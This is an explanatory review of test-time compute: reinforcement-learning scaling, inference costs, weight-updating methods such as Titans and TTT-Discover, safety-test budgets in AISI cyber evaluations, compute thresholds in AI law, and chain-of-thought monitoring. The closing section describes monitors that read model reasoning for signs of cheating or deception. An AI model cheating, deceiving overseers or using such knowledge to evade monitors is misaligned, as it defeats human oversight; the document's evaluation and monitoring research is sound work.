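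The multiple depends heavily on how one reads the graph. A rise from 33% to 66% makes s 16.5 instead of 15, which lowers the multiple to about 4,300. Ord's second curve agrees better with the original estimate. During the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but Ord infers the tenfold increase in its training from the same pattern that the comparison is supposed to confirm.

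Reinforcement learning yields poor returns partly because it gives a whole chain of thought a single score, while pre-training corrects the model at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training does.

Companies could do this at first because they were using so little computation for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, an increase of 9%. If the two are already equal, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. In October, Ord expected that they might get one more jump in reasoning ability without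 a large increase in total computation. A November version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allows for "another jump or two".

After that, in Ord's view, most gains from this kind of scaling would have to come from longer reasoning, which gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he argued that every kind of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to bring steady gains, so none can go on forever.

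### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for a task the model can already solve at some output length. It adds that further training can also enable a model to solve tasks that the earlier model could not have solved with any amount of computation. It disagrees about how long the cost lasts and how much the training graphs prove.

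Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold per year. If prices fell tenfold per year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

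Developers can lower the price of inference by training a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips with better software. Lower token prices alone would not have made the expensive o3 run competitive with a person. It used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would still cost $570 at $10 per million, the current output price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. That is more than a hundred times what a person charged.

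Epoch AI's trend greatly changes the comparison for the legal model. Suppose customers send a billion queries a year. If longer reasoning always adds 5 cents per query, the company pays $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years. If that extra cost falls tenfold each year, the company pays $50 million in the first year, $5 million in the second and $500,000 in the third, and the total never reaches $56 million. If it falls fivefold each year, the total stays below $63 million. Training for $50 million would still be slightly cheaper, but the difference would hardly matter.

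Prices have kept falling in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, 11 weeks after OpenAI released Astra. One pair of models is too little evidence for a yearly rate, and equal averages can hide differences. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on coding agents, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's output tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably can't be strong general agents.

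On reinforcement learning, Epoch AI objects that Ord reads slopes from a handful of points on graphs whose horizontal axes have no numbers. The objection about the axes is partly out of date, since Ord's November version includes a copy of the o1 graphs with relative amounts of computation marked, and they confirm the hundredfold range. The objection about the few points still stands. Epoch AI also argues that the slope isn't fixed. It cites a study in which one training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in computation, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If s were 30 instead of 15, a gain of 60 points would take 100 times more reinforcement learning, the same increase as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

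So the 10,000-fold figure is best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models. Ord acknowledges that it is hard to check for other models, because companies often keep their training curves confidential.

Ord's and Epoch AI's claims about cost conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different buyers. A shop that uses a model to answer refund questions needs the same ability every year, so its bill will fall sharply. A laboratory that always wants the best available model may move to harder problems as soon as the old ones get cheap, and so keep paying the high initial price that Ord describes.

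### Larger tasks or costlier answers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses that last point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It argues that models use more computation than they used to for two reasons, and that only the second is a concern. The first is that a model may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. The second is that the computation may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

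Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and a model can fix a one-hour bug for $2. Two companies want a model to build a feature that would take the programmer ten hours. The first waits for a better model, which builds it for $20. The second gets the old model to build it for $500, by running hundreds of attempts and checking them all.

| Job | Programmer | Model | Model's share of human cost |
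|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour bug | $100 | $2 | 2% |
| Ten-hour feature, better model | $1,000 | $20 | 2% |
| Ten-hour feature, old model | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |

The first company pays ten times as much per job as before, but the model still costs the same share of what the programmer would charge. Its bill could rise tenfold again for a hundred-hour project without changing that share. For the second company, the share has reached 50%, so it can only double before the model costs as much as the programmer. Another 25-fold rise would bring it to 1,250%, and hiring the programmer would be far cheaper.

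By this definition, the o3 run was a very pure case of inference scaling, because the puzzles stayed the same while the cost per puzzle rose from about 5 times the human price to about 900 times. The GPT-6 Astra results fit neither case, because the cost of playing the same games with the standard harness nearly halved from medium to maximum effort.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. It allows for exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it thinks heavy use of inference was probably important. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, since the post's charts illustrate the idea with invented data. If it is right, Ord's worry is considerably weaker, because a rising cost per task would mostly reflect more valuable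 tasks.

To settle the matter, someone would have to run successive models at many budgets on the same tasks, with known human times and costs. Redwood Research expects that doubling a model's budget will at first let it do tasks about twice as long, as it would for a person, but that beyond some length, doubling the task length might take eight times the budget even where answers are easy to check. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same 2% of human cost, the gain comes from a better model, but if it has to spend something like 50% to improve, the gain comes from inference scaling.

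A reader of the post suggested a quicker test, comparing how fast costs and task lengths double. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, then in a year length grows eightfold and cost sixteenfold, so the models become twice as expensive relative to people. This test needs much less data, but it can mislead if the record includes only the highest setting of each new model. A cheaper setting might have completed the same tasks, which only the full curve would show.

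Either test also has to include the cost of failed attempts. If a $20 attempt works half the time, each success costs $40 on average. If no program can check the results, there is also the cost of paying someone to check them.

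## Models that change their weights as they answer

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem normally starts each one with the same weights, so it learns nothing from the failures. Some experimental systems instead use part of the computation to update a small set of weights after reading some text or trying a solution, then continue with the new weights. Researchers call this test-time training and often call the weights that change "fast weights". In-place TTT, from the Berkeley comparison, is one example. The main systems have different aims, which determine whether the changed weights are useful after the model has answered.

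| Aim | Systems | The changed weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Handle a long input | Titans, HOPE, TTT-E2E | Usually reset when the input ends |
| Solve one hard problem | TTT-Discover | Not needed once there is a solution |
| Learn something lasting | SEAL | Kept for later questions |

### One update

The simplest version trains the model to predict the text it has just read. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the update after token t as

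Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where W stands for the fast weights, ℓₜ is the loss on token t and ∇ℓₜ is its gradient. This is the ordinary training rule, applied to the user's text.

Suppose a story has a dog called Bramble, and a single fast weight w sets the probability of "Bramble" after "the dog" to 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = −2, the probability is 12%. When the name appears, the gradient is −0.88, so with a learning rate of 1, w rises to −1.12 and the probability to 25%. A second appearance brings it to 41%. The model can still use the higher value of w after the text has left its context window, even though it has stored no copy of the text.

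When the story ends, the system usually resets w to −2, because the next user's dog probably has a different name. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" because typically no learning carries over once the memory is cleared. Resetting is not always best. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot that learned from continuous video of its workstation, where leaving out the reset led to a much larger improvement.

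### Titans and surprise

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). Attention, the mechanism that lets a model compare each token directly with earlier ones, covers a limited stretch of recent text, and the memory network covers the older text. Only the memory network's weights change as the model reads.

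The memory learns key-value pairs that the model computes from each token. Its loss is the squared difference between the value it returns for a key and the correct value. The gradient of this loss measures surprise, and it is zero if the memory already returns the correct value.

A rule based only on the current gradient could miss important details that follow a surprising event, so Titans carries part of each update forward. It also lets old memories fade:

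update = m × (previous update) − η × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × (old memory) + update

For each token, the model sets the step size η, the share m of the previous update that carries over, and the share α of the memory that fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and a surprising token has a gradient of −4. With η = 0.25, m = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the memory rises to 1. If the next two tokens cause no surprise, it still rises to 1.4 and then 1.51, because part of the first update carries over. After that it starts to fade. On a long-context test, removing the carry-over lowered the full memory network's accuracy from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing the fading instead lowered it to 85.6%.

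The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. Its two best variants averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary model of the same size. In another test, the models had to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. One Titans variant found it 97.4% of the time. DeltaNet and Mamba2, two competing designs that also compress their history, found it 5.4% and 0% of the time.

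That comparison left out the ordinary model, which keeps every token available. In the same group's later tests, an ordinary model found the number 94.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a version of Titans without attention. Outside researchers also found the original results difficult to reproduce because code was missing and several design choices were unclear (*Titans Revisited*, 2025).

### HOPE and layers that update at different rates

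In November 2025, Google presented a broader idea in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an ordinary language model as having parts that work at two extreme speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The HOPE model fills the gap between these speeds with a chain of layers that update at different rates.

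Suppose three layers update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. While the model reads 8,192 tokens, the first layer changes 16 times, the second four times and the third once. The first adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The third may still hold the lost information, which can return to the faster layers through their starting weights. HOPE also replaces attention with a version of Titans that adjusts its own learning rule as it reads.

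The largest HOPE model that the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on the language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model was still better at recalling details from a text, scoring 67.3% to HOPE's 41.9% on one test of extracting information from documents.

HOPE also did well on BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a very long text. It still performed well at 10 million tokens, while large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. But the researchers had fine-tuned HOPE, and not the large models, for this test. They acknowledge that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

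The experiments closest to continual learning used existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights. The researchers kept attention, made some of the other layers update at different rates, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, a model was given material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other in its context, and then translated phrases from both into English. An ordinary Llama model did far worse than when it was given each language separately. A version with three added levels of memory, given both languages, almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone.

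Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Transformer adds that Google's benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Translating an unfamiliar language is arguably a new skill, but the researchers chose the material and told the model what to do with it. Liu's higher standard for human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

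Asked how far the work goes towards continual learning, Behrouz, the lead author, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". *Nested Learning* says that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more. Transformer also quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton, who said that HOPE, with at most 1.3 billion weights, still seems far from use on anything beyond toy tasks.

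### Reading 128,000 tokens with an 8,000-token window

Tandon and colleagues' method, TTT-E2E, has a more familiar design. It starts with an ordinary language model but limits attention to the last 8,000 tokens. After each batch of 1,000 tokens, the model averages the gradients from those tokens and updates some of its weights, so it makes 128 updates while reading 128,000 tokens. The attention window has to be at least as long as the batch, or some tokens would leave the window before the model had trained on them.

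Only one type of layer changes, and only in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second layer of that type that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training. In a model with 760 million weights and 24 blocks, updating one or three blocks stored too little information. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was hardly better.

The starting weights need special preparation. If a model trains only to predict text with fixed weights, nothing ensures that it will improve when the weights begin to change. TTT-E2E instead practises the updates during training and minimises

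average over batches i of the loss on batch i with weights Wᵢ₋₁

The model scores each batch using weights updated on all the earlier batches. Improving the starting weights therefore requires calculating how they affect every later update, which involves gradients of gradients. In a small experiment using a model without attention, the updates barely helped unless the starting weights had been trained this way, in which case the model almost matched one with full attention.

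The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention. It also processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast, because the computation it needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. But most of its advantage in prediction came from early tokens, and it was already ahead before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the current text because later updates will prepare the model for what follows.

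TTT-E2E almost completely failed at finding one detail in a long text. The table shows how often the 3-billion-weight models found a hidden passkey.

| Length of text | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The window covers half of a 16,000-token text and a sixteenth of a 128,000-token one, so the scores are about what one would expect if the model found the passkey only when it was still in the window. The updates seem to have preserved the general character of the text, which helps with prediction, but not an arbitrary string like the passkey. A lawyer might be able to use such a model to get the gist of a long contract, but not to find the exact notice period.

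Slow training is another obstacle. TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and most pre-training uses short texts. The researchers proposed writing faster software or starting from an existing model, but had not yet tried either.

### Training on one problem

A model can also train on its own attempts at a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called TTT-Discover and uses it with OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b model. One run has 50 rounds. In each round, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and one gradient update changes a LoRA adapter. The run's 25,600 attempts cost about $500 in total.

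Ordinary reinforcement learning would aim for a high average score, but a researcher needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the advantage

A = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts) − 1

leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 1.1, and 1.1 would be a new record. Subtracting the average score, as in GRPO, gives advantages of −0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, so training rewards the good attempt almost as much as the record. With β = 10, the new formula gives about −1, −0.19 and 1.19, and only the record becomes more likely. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one stops distinguishing between good solutions later.

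The system also keeps earlier solutions and uses some as starting points. It favours those that have led to high scores but sometimes tries neglected ones. The table compares the results with the best human result and with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human | No training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
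| Program for an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

These were records at the time, though the contest margin was only about 0.01%. The researchers reported every problem they tried, including the failures. On another mathematical inequality, TTT-Discover reached 0.959, short of the 0.961 reached by Google's AlphaEvolve, and on a second chip-programming task it did not beat the best human. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the cell-data result, warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

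Further tests on the H100 program separated the effects of training and reusing solutions. The full method reached a runtime of 1,203 microseconds by the researchers' own measurement. Reuse without training reached 2,061, and training without reuse reached 5,274, barely better than the 5,352 with neither. Training therefore made a large difference here only when the model could build on its earlier solutions.

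The developer can delete the adapter after the run, because the result is a program or a mathematical construction that anyone can check and use without the model that produced it. Deleting the adapter restores the original weights, so it doesn't matter if the adapter made the model much worse at something else, such as French. A company pays the $500 only once, however many times it runs the finished program.

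The method needs a score that rises gradually, such as speed. A proof is either right or wrong, so the model learns nothing until an attempt succeeds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, dealt with this by generating easier versions of a problem and training on those first.

*Evolving in Thought Space*, a follow-up from October 2026, trains only a small model, which takes less compute than training a large one. The small model suggests high-level changes to a solution, and a larger model with fixed weights then writes the new program.

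### SEAL and lasting changes

SEAL, from MIT, is meant to produce lasting changes. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training data, which they call a "self-edit". For example, given a shop's new 14-day refund policy, the model might write that a customer who bought something 20 days ago can no longer return it. The system then trains a LoRA adapter on such statements so that the model can answer questions about the policy without having it in the prompt.

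The model learns to write useful self-edits by trial and error. For each practice passage, it writes several self-edits, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each. The system then tests the copies on questions about the passage and fine-tunes the original model to write more self-edits like the most successful one. The researchers first tried GRPO and another common reinforcement learning method, but found them unstable.

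SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about Wikipedia passages that were no longer in the prompt. Its self-edits also worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1. This is consistent with the twenty-facts experiment, where varied examples worked much better than repeated statements.

In a second test, the model chose how to train on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. It could rotate or flip the example grids to create more data, and set the learning rate and the number of passes. After practice, 72.5% of its self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before practice and none when the model only read the examples. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. The researchers had also selected puzzles that this small model, with 1 billion weights, could solve after suitable training, so the 72.5% can't be compared with ordinary ARC-AGI scores.

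SEAL still forgets earlier material as edits accumulate. Its reward measures only how well the model answers questions about the new passage, so it doesn't penalize edits that damage older knowledge. Including questions about earlier passages in the reward could discourage such damage, but would require more testing after each trial edit.

### Larger models and released products

The methods for long input have the least evidence at large scale. The largest models in the published tests of HOPE and TTT-E2E are an adapted model with 8 billion weights and a model trained from scratch with 3 billion. TTT-Discover uses a model with about 120 billion weights, but it trains only an adapter and solves one problem at a time.

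As of early December 2026, no released frontier model is publicly known to change its weights while answering a user, but companies disclose little about their designs, so one could be doing this. One practical reason to keep weights fixed is that a company can process many users' requests together when they all use the same weights. Test-time training gives each conversation its own version of some of them. In the TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, 88 million change. At two bytes per weight, that is 176 megabytes for each conversation, or 176 gigabytes for a thousand at once. An ordinary model also stores data for each conversation, but that data grows with the length of the text, so separate weights are most likely to be worthwhile for very long inputs.

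## Safety tests and readable reasoning when computation varies

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network. Test-time training complicates this, because the weights may change after the test. Even with fixed weights, a model can do more when it has more computation, so a test at one token budget doesn't show what the model could do with a larger one.

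Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half the tasks in a hacking test. The company has an old model and a new one, with these scores (all figures in this example are invented).

| Tokens per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | 10% |
| 4 million | 14% | 26% |
| 16 million | 20% | 42% |
| 32 million | 23% | 50% |
| 64 million | 26% | 58% |

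If the company tests with 4 million tokens per task, the new model scores 26% and seems well short of the threshold, but it reaches the threshold with 32 million. At $2 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $64 per task instead of $8, which would hardly stop a determined criminal. A small budget also hides most of the progress between the two models, which score 2 points apart at 1 million tokens and 32 points apart at 64 million.

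In the example, each doubling of the budget adds a fixed number of points, 3 for the old model and 8 for the new one. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found roughly this pattern in its cybersecurity tests. A real curve must flatten eventually, but if it is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Cybersecurity tests with up to 100 million tokens

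In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves on seven benchmarks, two of which are AISI's own cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 self-contained tasks. AISI ran ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on these tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Five models tried it, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens each.

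Every model made five attempts at each task. The software told the model when it had succeeded, but gave no hints about partial progress.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the self-contained tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time.

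| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The strongest models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Using twenty times as many tokens therefore made the estimated horizon six or seven times as long. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the others because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours according to an earlier AISI report. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

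The budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months on the smaller budget, they would double about every three months on the larger one.

One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew as the time a person would need raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long takes five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than its formula predicts, so they are only a rough guide.

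More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts worked worst on tasks where the agent acts in a lasting environment, such as a computer system. A test that allows many short attempts can therefore still understate what an agent would achieve in one long attempt.

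AISI's latest result shows how little a successful attempt may cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, so the result shows the model's capability but not how it would respond to an ordinary customer.

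### How evaluators choose a budget

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task for its regular time-horizon estimates, although it knows this understates the models' abilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for the limit. It makes old and new models comparable, and without it recent models succeed so often that there are too few failures to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and without the limit it also solved the sixth every time.

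So the limit is better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a model is safe to release. For that decision, the test budget should be at least as large as the one a likely attacker could have. AISI has started to test models at several budgets, including very large ones.

Other published tests use very different limits. McFadyen and colleagues list typical budgets of 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million for FrontierMath. Some benchmarks limit the time or the number of turns, so the researchers had to estimate the token equivalent from their own runs. Without that conversion, a reader can't tell whether two models with different scores had the same chance to succeed.

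Cost is the main argument for small budgets. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model. At $2 per million, that is $35,500. Successful runs stop early, so the real bill would be lower, but each further gain of the same size in success rate requires doubling the budget. AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no harder tasks. An evaluator could then justify a limit by showing that scores had stopped rising with budget.

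### METR's time horizons

METR also measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, but its headline figure, the horizon, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

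METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set budgets differently from AISI's standard approach. Models had no time limit and a generous token limit, so they failed only by submitting a wrong answer. This approach is better for finding out what a model can do. But a token limit that is generous for a one-hour task may be far too small for a 27-hour one, and in AISI's tests the newest models would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

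Long horizons are also hard to measure for reasons unrelated to tokens. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that models came close to solving them all. When a model solves nearly every task, a test can show that the model's horizon is long but not how long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need.

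Errors in those human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that no variation of the method changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But if METR happened to time unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend would change little because the same error would affect old and new models alike, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. The public data can't rule that out.

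Programs can't score some important abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring performance on such tasks across compute budgets would be slow, because experts would have to read the answers from every budget.

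Even for software, a model's time horizon doesn't directly measure how useful or dangerous the model is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. An attacker who can retry without getting caught may need a success rate far below 50%, while an employer may need 99%, a level METR can't measure accurately without many more tasks.

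### Laws that count training computation

Many AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An American executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few large models.

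Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that test-time compute could undermine this approach. Ord's rule of thumb is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is below both thresholds. If its users spend 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the usual computation on an answer, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The unchanged model then performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

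The law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as how a company built it. Ord considers this a different and harder kind of rule, because the present thresholds are meant to identify dangerous systems rather than dangerous uses. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would complicate the present rule, and since nearly all leading models now have such training, it might effectively lower the threshold for everyone.

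A released model can also become more capable without any change to its weights when people find better ways to run it. For example, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Cheaper chips can have a similar effect by making large compute budgets affordable. A safety test at release therefore needs a margin for later improvements, or someone has to repeat the test later.

The rules of 2026 still rely on training computation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to answer users. METR summarised the law for laboratory staff that month, along with the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

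The best defence of these thresholds is that they are meant to decide which companies must assess their models, not to measure danger directly. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists test-time compute among the things to adjust so that tests don't understate a model's abilities. The European Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk category on other grounds, including its capabilities. A threshold can work this way as long as the first models to become dangerous are also among the largest.

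AISI's results give some support to that condition. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, although four earlier models had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successors always did. Extra computation didn't make up for a weaker model in either case. Ord acknowledged in 2025 that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau that no further computation can pass. Ord also expected companies to keep raising those plateaus, which fits AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

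The defence is weaker for later, smaller models. Once a large model can do something, developers may find a way to make a smaller one do it with less training and more inference. The smaller model could fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice it before acting. The company might never have had to run the tests that would reveal the problem.

Ord also expected heavy inference to bring some safety benefits. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation per task, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips at launch. Stolen or openly released weights would also be less useful, because whoever had them would still need to pay for the computation. That expense helps against someone who wants to run a model on a huge scale, but much less if one successful attack is enough, as the $50 run on Zero Energy suggests.

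A company may also use a lot of inference compute internally to produce training data for its next model. Ord warns that its best systems could then improve a great deal without outsiders knowing, because the EU's rules require oversight only when a company deploys a model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

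### How well a monitor can read a chain of thought

Longer reasoning can make a model more capable and therefore more dangerous, but it also gives an overseer more text to read. Companies use a monitor, usually another language model, to check chains of thought for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. To measure it, OpenAI built three groups of evaluations, 13 in total, with 24 environments.

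| Type | Set-up | What the monitor must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The same problem with and without a change, such as an added hint | Whether the change affected the answer |
| Process | A problem with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome | A task where a program can detect a property such as cheating | Whether the output has that property |

The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form

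(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero.

OpenAI found that monitorability generally improved as models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer. There were exceptions, and monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user. OpenAI showed the effect of length in graphs and didn't give a single figure for its size.

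The monitor can also use more test-time compute. Monitors that reasoned for longer made better predictions, and they gained more from the extra reasoning when they could see the chain of thought. If a weaker, trusted model has to oversee a stronger one, the company can therefore give the weaker model more time to reason.

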